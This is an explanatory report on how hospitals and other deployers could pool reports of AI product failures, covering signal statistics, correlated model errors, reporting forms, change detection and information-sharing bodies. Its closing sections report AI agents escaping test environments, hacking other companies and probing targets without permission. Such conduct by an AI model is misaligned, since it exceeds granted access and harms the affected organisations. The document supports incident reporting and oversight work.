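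The agency also warns that duplicates are common. A doctor, a pharmacist and a safety team may each report the same letter. If the 12 reports describe only 5 letters, the PRR falls from 3 to about 1.3 and the signal disappears. Duplicates are harder to spot when reports arrive without names, which is another reason for a central body to know who sent each one.

Publicity can create a false signal. If the network warns its members about missing allergies, staff will start to look for them, and 12 reports could become 24 within months even though the tool has not changed. The PRR would then rise to 5.7. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. The network can partly guard against it by checking whether the PRR was already high before the warning.

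Reports on one product can also hide a fault in another, which drug regulators call masking. Suppose a rival product starts omitting allergies after a bad update, and members send in 90 reports of this. Omitted allergies now account for 120 of the 1,590 reports on products other than the letter tool, and the letter tool's PRR falls to 0.8, though the tool is no safer than before.

Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. Three omitted allergies in 50 reports would also give a PRR of 3, but with a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 9.5, so the result could easily be due to chance. A network that tests every product for every kind of failure will also get many false alarms. With 50 products and 40 kinds of failure, it would test 2,000 combinations, and about 50 of them (2.5%) could pass the confidence test by luck even if no product had a distinctive fault. The European Medicines Agency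 suggests limiting false alarms by requiring more reports before anyone investigates, because requiring a higher ratio could miss real faults that raise it only a little.

Reports are weakest at revealing harm that has many other causes, because nobody suspects the product. According to the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, insurance and medical records could have revealed the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks about four years before reports of side effects did. A wrong dose of warfarin that looks normal would be similarly hard to detect from reports. Once a network suspects such a fault, it should ask members to search their records rather than wait for more reports.

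### Why a shared model fails at many sites

Pooling works only if the same fault occurs at more than one site. This often happens with AI products because sites that use the same product usually depend on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it. Hospitals may therefore share a fault even if they bought different products.

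*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compared AI agents running on the same model, on different models from one vendor, and on models from different vendors. In all three arrangements tested, agents on the same model failed together significantly more often than agents on different models. When the models differed, sharing a vendor made no consistent difference. Using different vendors reduced the problem only slightly. One measure of how strongly failures went together was 0.43 for the same model and 0.38 for models from different vendors.

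Several studies find that different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more alike as models improved.

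Newer models still share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found more shared wrong answers among 38 models than chance would produce. They measured how much structure two models' writing had in common by how well a compression program could shrink it. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar. They treat the whole deployed configuration as what varies, because instructions and settings also shape what a model writes.

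Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real patient cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were independent. Part of that difference may only reflect that some cases are harder than others.

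*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measured similarity between models can almost vanish when the researcher chooses a different baseline for independence. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain why models agree, but it matters less to a hospital, which mainly wants to know whether it will get the same wrong letter as a neighbouring hospital.

Outcomes are also correlated in real use. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied for ten jobs got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data on 108 large US employers that probably shared few vendors. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to avoid shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared algorithms raise the risk of people being rejected everywhere.

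### When shared failures help, and when they hide

Sharing a fault helps hospitals detect it. Their reports can be counted together because they have the same cause, and an example from one hospital lets the others test for the fault. A bad update can also produce a cluster of reports. At the usual rate, the forty hospitals would together average 0.4 reports of missing allergies a month, and would get three or more in less than 1% of months. If three arrive in the month after an update, the network should ask the vendor what changed. Clusters are harder to recognise when changes are staggered, as they were with Claude Code.

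The PRR works less well when products share a fault, because it assumes that most of the other products don't have it. If half the products in the comparison run on the same model as the letter tool and omit allergies just as often, they raise the 2% and weaken the signal. A network that records the underlying model can leave those products out of the comparison, though it may have to ask vendors which model they use.

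They also make a second opinion less useful. A doctor who gets the same answer from two AI products may take this as confirmation when both have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that an AI checker, used to mark other models' answers, passed wrong ones when it would have made the same error itself. If all forty hospitals use such a checker, it will miss the same failures at every site. Getting a different answer on a second try doesn't rule out a fault in the product, since Sharma and colleagues found that a system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates.

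Shared blind spots make the 86% too optimistic. The Poisson calculation assumes each failure has an independent one-in-ten chance of being reported, but if the tool makes the same mistake at every hospital, staff may miss it at all of them. Suppose the missing allergy is equally likely to be a kind of error staff spot 20% of the time or a kind they never spot. The average capture rate is still 10% and the network still expects 4.8 reports, but its chance of getting three or more falls to about 50%. Adding hospitals would hardly help, because if staff never spot this kind of error, the new hospitals would miss it too. People who compare a fixed number of letters with the patients' records could still find it, because they don't rely on a busy doctor noticing the omission.

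## What a report must contain to be useful elsewhere

A hospital that hears that another hospital's AI note-taker recorded a wrong dose wants to know whether its own makes the same mistake. If the fault were in an infusion pump, it could compare model numbers. But two customers may have very different configurations of an AI product under the same name. One hospital's note-taker may read the patient's existing medication list, which another hospital never connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes. Customers can reach it through a website, an API (a direct connection for software) or other companies' products. AI agents can vary even more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which turns the model's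 output into actions, and a scaffold of tools and memory.

Even a single hospital can get two different notes from one recording, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Without that randomness, small variations still remain, partly because the vendor's computers process many customers' requests together.

The product may also change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten companies hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the companies they asked about the changes, two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply. A version name does not guarantee which model answers a request. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion,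 according to its public change log (cited in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### A form for the wrong dose

A report therefore has to describe both the failure and its circumstances. The form below is filled in for the warfarin case with invented entries. In this example, the pharmacist caught the error before the patient took a tablet.

| Field | Entry |
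|---|---|
| Product and version | The note-taker, app version 4.2. Underlying model unknown |
| Date and time | Consultation on 10 November 2026 at 10:40. Noticed on 11 November |
| Configuration | Outpatient template, in English. Reads the patient's medication list. Hospital's own instruction: "List all current drugs with doses" |
| Input | Script with an invented patient: the doctor mentions the old dose of 5 mg, then tells the patient to take 3 mg from tomorrow |
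| Output | "Warfarin 5 mg daily" |
| Expected result | "Warfarin 3 mg daily" |
| Severity | Near miss. Could have caused serious bleeding |
| How staff noticed | Pharmacist queried the dose. The doctor had already signed the note |
| Attempts to reproduce | 20 runs of the script on 12 November. Wrong dose in 3 |
| Exposure | About 50,000 notes since June. Nobody has checked them systematically |
| Vendor's response | Hospital reported the fault on 12 November. Vendor acknowledged it on 13 November but has given no explanation |

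Recording the exact time a note was written helps because hospitals often cannot see which model wrote it. If the vendor later reveals that it replaced the model on the evening of 9 November, the network can separate reports about notes written before the change from those about notes written after it.

The configuration takes the most work to record, and busy staff will be tempted to leave it out. In this case, it shows that the medication list still had 5 mg when the tool wrote the draft, so the wrong dose could have come from the list rather than from the conversation.

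Few hospitals would want to circulate a recording of a real patient, even if privacy law allowed it, so staff write a short script and read it aloud to the AI note-taker. They should check that the script still produces the error. If it doesn't, they can restore details of the real conversation one at a time, such as the order in which the doctor mentioned the doses. The script's 3 failures in 20 runs don't show how often ordinary notes go wrong, because few consultations resemble the script.

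A report should state the expected result even if it seems obvious, because an analyst without medical training could not tell that 5 mg was wrong. Some of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted also suggested describing the expected behaviour next to what happened.

They also pointed out that a failure may look minor for one person and be severe across a whole population. A network should therefore record how much harm one failure could do separately from how often it happens. The exposure entry helps show how often, but only if it is recorded with the fact that nobody has checked the notes. Otherwise, one known error in 50,000 notes would look reassuring.

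Knowing how staff noticed the error also helps other hospitals judge whether their own lack of reports means the error is not happening there. A hospital whose pharmacists do not review outpatient prescriptions would probably miss it, so having no reports is weak evidence that it has not occurred.

Few people will fill in eleven fields for an error they have already corrected. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted detailed ones. A network could require only the product, the time, the draft and a short description, and have its paid analyst collect the rest by phone.

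### What the published templates lack

The main published templates were not designed for sharing reports between organisations that use the same product. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template, which is intended for policymakers. It has 29 fields, selected from 88 in four existing schemes. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the incident, details of the reporter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The product's name and version, the date and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional. A report could therefore satisfy the framework without naming the product. Such a report might still help a government see what kinds of harm AI does, but it would be useless to another organisation using the product.

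Sidhu and colleagues' template comes closer. It requires the model's name and version, and a description of what the system did without guessing at the cause. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can send an initial report and add to it later under the same report number. A network should copy both ideas. The template has an optional field for the deployment's configuration, but none for attempts to reproduce the failure or for the number of uses.

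FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system that builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. Its designers compared 12 existing forms and schemes, which had between 7 and 53 fields. AI developers said they needed to know the version, the access channel and the location, but most of the forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required. A few yes-or-no questions at the start determine which of the others appear.

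| What a fellow deployer needs | OECD | Sidhu and colleagues | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Optional | Required for the model | System required |
| Configuration | No field for settings | Optional | None listed |
| Steps to reproduce | Optional | None | Optional |
| Number of uses | None | None | None listed, but a rating of how common the flaw is |

FLARE-AI's optional fields include a session identifier that a developer can use to find the conversation in its own logs. The developer may therefore have less need for a description of the configuration, but other deployers cannot see those logs and have only the report.

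FLARE-AI's best feature for a network is its routing. When a reporter tags a model, the system suggests sending the report to that model's developer and to relevant security bodies and incident databases, but not to other customers. The reporter chooses who receives it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe a subscription system in which anyone interested in a tag such as "Llama 3.3" receives the reports that carry it. This would suit deployers better, but a hospital may not know which model its AI note-taker uses, so each report should carry a tag for the product and, if anyone can identify the model, a tag for that too.

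### From report to alert

Suppose the network's analyst receives nine reports of wrong doses in a month, and two of them, one from a pharmacist and one from a safety team, describe the same warfarin note. The analyst should merge those two. The other seven concern different patients, so the analyst should link them under one reference number but keep them separate, because the number of cases is evidence.

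Software can suggest which reports match. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and recommended comparing their meaning rather than their exact wording. But similar complaints can have different causes. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened Claude's answers. Anthropic, quoted in InfoQ (2025), said that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, creating "a confusing mix of reports". An analyst who merged all the reports as "Claude has got worse" would have searched for one cause. Keeping the original reports is safer because the analyst can then split a group later.

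Next, a second hospital runs the script. If the error appears in 15% of runs, as it did at the first hospital, a single attempt has an 85% chance of producing a correct note, so a reply of "works fine here" after one try gives the network almost no information. The chance that every note is correct is 44% with five attempts and 4% with 20. Even the 4% figure is a little optimistic, because the first hospital's 3 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 3% to 38%.

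Twenty clean runs also don't prove that the two hospitals differ. If both had the same fault, and three of the combined 40 runs failed, all three failures would occur at the first hospital about 12% of the time. If each hospital ran the script 60 times, and the first had nine failures while the second had none, the chance of that split under the same fault would be only about one in 700. The first hospital should also repeat its runs on the same day as the second, because a silent update between the two tests could look like a difference between the hospitals.

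The second hospital starts with its own configuration to separate a product fault from a local one. Suppose it has never connected its medication list and still gets the wrong dose in 4 of 20 runs. The error can then occur without the list, so the product is more likely to be at fault. If the error doesn't occur, the hospital can copy the first hospital's settings one at a time until it does. The cause might be an instruction the first hospital wrote, such as "take doses from the medication list". The vendor could fairly call that a local mistake, but the network should still warn members, because another hospital may have written the same instruction.

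How much confirmation an alert needs depends on the possible harm. The network can wait for a second site to confirm a misspelt street name, but if an error could cause serious bleeding, the network should send out the first credible report at once, marked "unconfirmed", with the script and a suggestion for which records to search.

Vendors already publish alerts that they update over time. In *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated notices, Anthropic first announced an investigation, then added another affected model on 12 September. Ten minutes later it reported that it had found the causes and deployed a fix for each. It kept monitoring and marked the incident resolved only on 17 September.

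A network should withdraw an alert if the error turns out to be local to one hospital, and tell everyone who received it why. If the vendor announces a fix, members can rerun the script before the network closes the alert. If forty hospitals each ran it 20 times without an error, they could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the product's failure rate on that script was below one in 267. The closing notice should still give the dates of the faulty version, because a fix does not correct notes that doctors have already signed.

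Rerunning a test also helps when customers no longer believe the vendor. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Members who can run the test themselves don't have to take the vendor's word that a fault is fixed, and a vendor that has fixed it can show them.

### Running the same cases everywhere

Members can run a shared test set on a schedule instead of waiting for failures. For example, the forty hospitals could record 50 scripted consultations, including the warfarin script, and play them to their note-takers every Monday. A simple program would compare the doses in the drafts with the correct ones.

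Suppose an update raises the error rate on these cases from 2% to 6%. A single hospital with 50 cases would go from about one error to three, but it would see three or more about 8% of the time even without the update. The whole network, with 2,000 cases, would go from about 40 errors to 120, which is far too large a rise to be chance. Knowing which hospitals got worse, and when, also helps to locate the cause. If every hospital gets worse in the same week, the vendor probably changed something. If only those with a connected medication list get worse, the connection is the first thing to check. If one hospital gets worse alone, it should check its own recent changes. When a vendor releases an update gradually, this pattern will be less clear for a few weeks.

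Cost can end even a small scheme of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Forty members could have shared that cost for less than 13 cents a day each.

A fixed test set finds only the failures somebody thought to include, so it works best alongside reports, with each confirmed failure added as a new case. Vendors may also tune their products, deliberately or not, to pass cases they have seen. The network still has to give the vendor the warfarin script, since engineers need an example to fix the fault. It can then write a private version for its own use, with a different drug and different wording.

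### Detecting a silent change

Researchers have found much cheaper ways to detect that a hosted model has changed, though not whether the change is for the worse. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services report the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The 2025 method by Chauvin and colleagues sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. Each value wobbles slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages it over many requests. The test statistic is

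*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average values in an earlier and a later batch of requests. To judge whether *S* is large, the method shuffles the requests between the two batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supplied these values. The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's visible output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts with two almost equally probable first tokens. An unchanged model keeps switching between the two, even at the setting that normally makes it choose the most probable token. A small change to the model tends to make one token clearly more probable, and then only that token appears.

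Suppose the tie is exact, and the tester samples a border input 50 times at the start and *m* times later, raising an alarm if a token seen in one batch is missing from the other. The test would miss a broken tie only if the first 50 samples had all given the same token, which practically never happens. It would raise a false alarm if an unchanged model gave the same token *m* times in a row. The probability of that is about 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, or 25% for three samples and 0.2% for ten. The researchers took three samples but averaged the results over five prompts, which makes a chance run on one prompt matter less.

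Both papers measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The costs below are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities (2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 fixed algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
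| Border inputs (2026) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three figures come from one experiment on five small models and the last from another on nine, so small differences between them mean little. The researchers made the changes themselves, for example by training a model a little further or deleting some of its internal values, and many were tiny.

A network cannot work out from an AUC of 0.9 how many false alarms to expect. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms. The researchers therefore set stricter conditions when they tested live services. The 2025 study counted a change only if *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The 2026 study monitored 53 services for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. It found eight, one of which was confirmed by Together AI's change log. Nobody knows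 how many of the others were real, because companies rarely publish what they changed.

Either method could be an easy way to tell when to run the shared test set early. But hospitals usually cannot send a lone "x" to the model inside a note-taker, so they would need the vendor to run the check or give them access. A check on the model can also miss changes to the product around it. Anthropic says the three changes that worsened Claude Code in 2026 did not affect its API, so monitoring the API would not have detected them. Playing the warfarin script to the finished product every Monday takes more work, but it tests the tool that doctors use.

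## How cybersecurity sharing centres work

A network of deployers needs a body to collect reports and scripts and send them out to members. Companies facing cyberattacks have run such bodies for more than 25 years. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, a plan for protecting power, banking, telecommunications and other essential US services from attack. Private companies owned most of these services, so the directive encouraged them to set up a centre that would collect and analyse their reports, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and government. It left the design to industry, which built a separate centre for each sector. Banks founded one of the first, FS-ISAC (for financial services), in 1999. Hospitals, water companies, technology firms and state governments later got their own.

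### A fraudulent email goes through the centre

Suppose a bank in FS-ISAC receives an email that appears to come from its payroll company but links to a fake login page. Two employees type in their passwords before the security team notices. Practice varies between centres, but the bank's report would typically go through these steps.

The security team logs in to the centre's members-only website and enters the wording of the email, the address of the fake page and the time the email arrived. The team doesn't have to say how many employees fell for the email. It can sign the report or ask the centre to leave its name off.

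An analyst then removes anything that could identify the bank, such as an employee's name in the greeting. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free exchange that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016, has a similar step. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviews AIS. According to the office's 2020 report, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, CISA's analysts delete personal data and other sensitive details that have no direct bearing on the threat. CISA also needs a company's consent before it tells other federal agencies who sent the information, according to the office's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

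Next, the analyst checks whether anyone else has reported the same page. If three other banks have, somebody is probably targeting the whole sector. The analyst then writes a bulletin that includes advice, such as what to search for in the email logs.

The bulletin needs a label showing how widely recipients may share it. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The last column of the table below suggests how a network of hospitals could apply the protocol to information about the wrong warfarin dose.

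| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The hospital's name, in a call with the analyst |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The hospital's own instruction to the tool |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | Advice on which records to search, which a hospital group could pass to the clinics it serves |
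| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The script |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The notice that the vendor has fixed the fault |

The source of the information chooses its Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely must ask the source for permission. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, chose TLP:CLEAR for its bulletin *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), which summarises a public government announcement.

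Hospitals could adopt these labels immediately, but the labels have two weaknesses. TLP is a convention and doesn't override freedom of information laws, so a city that receives a TLP:AMBER report may still have to release it. The labels also don't settle whether the vendor may read a report. Under TLP:GREEN, "community" means the whole cybersecurity community unless somebody defines it differently, and that includes many vendors. Banks that share reports of fraudulent emails don't have this problem, because the sender is clearly outside their community. A network of deployers would have to state in its rules whether the vendor may read its reports.

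The bulletin then goes out by email, and often also as a file that members' software can read. STIX is a standard language for describing threats in such files, and TAXII is a standard way of sending them. In the bank's case, the file would contain the address of the fake page, the date from which the warning applies and the TLP label. Another bank's firewall could then block the page without anyone reading the bulletin.

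For an error such as a wrong warfarin dose, which a firewall can't stop, the closest equivalent would be a file containing the recorded script and the expected dose. Members' software could add the file to their Monday tests automatically.

Finally, members reply. One reports the same email with a different link, and another points out that one of the addresses belongs to a harmless marketing company. The analyst updates or corrects the bulletin. Without such replies, the centre cannot tell whether anybody used the bulletin.

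### Dues, vetting and staff

FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC, its counterpart for health organisations, charge annual dues that rise with the size of the member and help pay for analysts. New members have to show that they belong to the sector and agree to keep information confidential, because attackers who read the bulletins would learn which of their addresses had been detected and could stop using them. A network for AI failures would have to screen applicants for other reasons, since they might work for the vendor or for a rival that wants a list of faults in the vendor's product.

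Depending on one sponsor is risky for a sharing centre. MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, relied on federal support until 2025, when CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC. According to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), CISA now offers grants, free tools and direct help instead. CIS warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. MS-ISAC turned to membership fees, which are hardest on the small governments that most need help. In a 2024 survey that StateScoop cites, 80% of respondents had fewer than five employees who worked only on security.

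AIS had a sponsor but hardly any staff. DHS OIG found that nobody worked on it full-time in 2017 or 2018. Its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

### How well Automated Indicator Sharing works

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) publish little about how much their members share, so the best public figures come from audits of the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme. An indicator is a single piece of threat information, such as the address of a hostile server. AIS differs from an ISAC in that the government runs it and it mainly exchanges machine-readable files, but both depend on organisations volunteering information for the benefit of others. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has counted the organisations that do this through AIS for years.

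| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The Record, reporting on an earlier audit, says CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute information. The number of indicators shared changed even more sharply. It fell largely because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped sharing in 2022, citing security concerns that the auditors did not specify. It recovered in 2024 mostly because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and passed on data from its own customers.

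That platform added more than 4 million entries to the collection for federal agencies and more than 4 million to the collection open to all participants, so it supplied over 8 million of the year's 10.3 million entries. These totals overstate the amount of information, because AIS sends many of the same indicators to both groups and counts them twice.

Most participants receive information but don't share any. DHS OIG found that 2 of 188 participants contributed anything through AIS in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts a similar outcome, in which everyone waits for somebody else to share. Practical obstacles probably also played a part. Some participants could not get their file formats to work with AIS, and others asked for training in how to send information back. A small organisation may also have nothing to send that a large security company hasn't already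 seen.

In cybersecurity, a few contributors can protect everyone, because once one bank reports a fake login page, a thousand others can block it. A few contributors are less likely to be enough for rare product failures, because a network may need reports from many sites before anyone suspects a pattern. If deployers contributed at the 2018 AIS rate, only one or two of the forty hospitals would report anything. Two hospitals that catch one in ten missing allergies would take more than 12 years, on average, to produce three reports.

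Participants also complained about the quality of the indicators. The auditors questioned 17 participants for the 2020 report, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Some had received false alarms. Five called AIS effective or helpful. In earlier interviews, some participants could not tell whether an indicator required action or was only for their information. Reports on AI products will need even more background.

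The 2025 report is more favourable, as the participants interviewed found AIS useful. But the auditors had approached 135 participants and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. People who reply to a survey about a programme probably value it more than those who don't.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Some participants are ISACs that can pass information on to their own members, so the cost per organisation that benefits is lower. But this is still a lot of money for a system that relies so heavily on one contributor, and a network would probably get better reports by spending the same amount on phone calls to its members.

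### What exists for AI in late 2026

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among ways of making AI more secure. But the new sharing bodies are mostly still plans, and nearly all of them deal with attacks. The table shows what a hospital could expect if it reported the warfarin dosing error.

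| Body | State in late 2026 | Would it handle the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Proposed in July 2025, with no known opening date | Probably not. The proposal concerns security threats |
| Existing ISACs | Operating | Unlikely. They focus on threats and attackers |
| ANCHOR-CI | Announced by the government in July 2026 | A member could mention it, but the councils advise government |
| SAFE | Draft published in August 2026 | No, unless the failure also breached security or confidentiality |

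The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about phishing, malicious software and weaknesses in models. It would therefore cover weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but not errors in ordinary use, such as an AI note-taker confusing two doses.

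In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, had no timeline for the AI information-sharing centre. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him calling it "a pre-decisional memo". Andersen also said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group". Industry proposed SAFE six months after his comments.

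IT-ISAC, the technology sector's own centre, thinks the AI-ISAC is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, know their sectors and have trusted channels to government. This is a persuasive case against a new centre for sharing information about attacks. IT-ISAC doesn't address product failures, but part of its argument applies to them too. Health-ISAC already has hospitals as members, and adding a service there would probably cost less than starting a new organisation. Health-ISAC would need to hire people who can recognise a wrong dose, which takes different skills from recognising malicious software.

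A centre that serves one sector would be less suitable for a fault in a general-purpose model, because the fault can appear in several sectors. For example, a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's complaints software may run on the same model and both ignore the more recent of two figures. Neither sector's centre would see the other's reports unless the two centres shared them.

ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, replaces an advisory council that the government shut down in 2025. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the official notice, which describes forums for reviewing threats, discussing possible vulnerabilities and forming recommendations. CISA appoints the members, and an exemption from the usual transparency law lets them meet in private, which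 may help them speak frankly, including about a supplier. But Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) describes it as a body that advises the Secretary of Homeland Security. A hospital without a seat would hear of a warning only if somebody passed it on.

The White House has started two other projects. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes a clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, that uses advanced AI to find and help fix security flaws in essential services. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts say the government oversold the clearinghouse, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. A White House task force on AI followed in October. In November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies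 and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Neither project appears to offer deployers a place to report ordinary AI errors.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to what deployers need. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the proposal for comment on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend precautions. It could also publish reusable tests and reference configurations. A hospital could run these tests, which would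 be similar to the warfarin script, on its own AI product.

The draft invites deployers to take part, and it covers incidents even when no attacker is involved. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would have to report such an event even if the AI system mistook a real target for a simulation.

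The wrong warfarin dose falls outside this list. If the same note-taker copied one patient's history into a letter to another patient, the hospital might have to report it, because the tool would have disclosed confidential information. SAFE could therefore receive a report about a harmless detail in the wrong letter but none about a dose that could kill someone. The Linux Foundation's announcement refers more broadly to "AI operational failures", so the scope could still widen, and deployers who want this could ask for it by responding to the draft.

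Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a report. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, where legal and security constraints allow, and an update on the fix within 90. Members would also keep the prompts, permissions and records of each action the AI agent took. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared the agent's harness, which can record all of this, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

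NVIDIA says it modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots who report to NASA can avoid a penalty for many unintentional violations, but SAFE offers its members no formal legal protection. Its backers hope that members will report anyway because they are used to sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, organisations can welcome a draft without going on to share anything, and most AIS participants never contributed after joining.

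OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance as of August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, although the proposal followed incidents in which their models escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's models hacked, then helped to write the draft. A deployer could still report a failure of either company's model, but SAFE could not use its membership rules to make the vendor respond.

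*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who argues that the usual channels for security flaws don't suit AI agents. An agent's failure may vary from one run to the next, and there may be no patch to issue. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries something forbidden and fails never makes the news.

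### When the vendor is a member

Rival banks share threat information partly because they face the same attackers, but hospitals that report an AI product's faults are reporting on their own supplier. The vendor might also sponsor the hospitals' network or be a member of it, so its staff may be on the next members' call with a hospital that has reported a fault.

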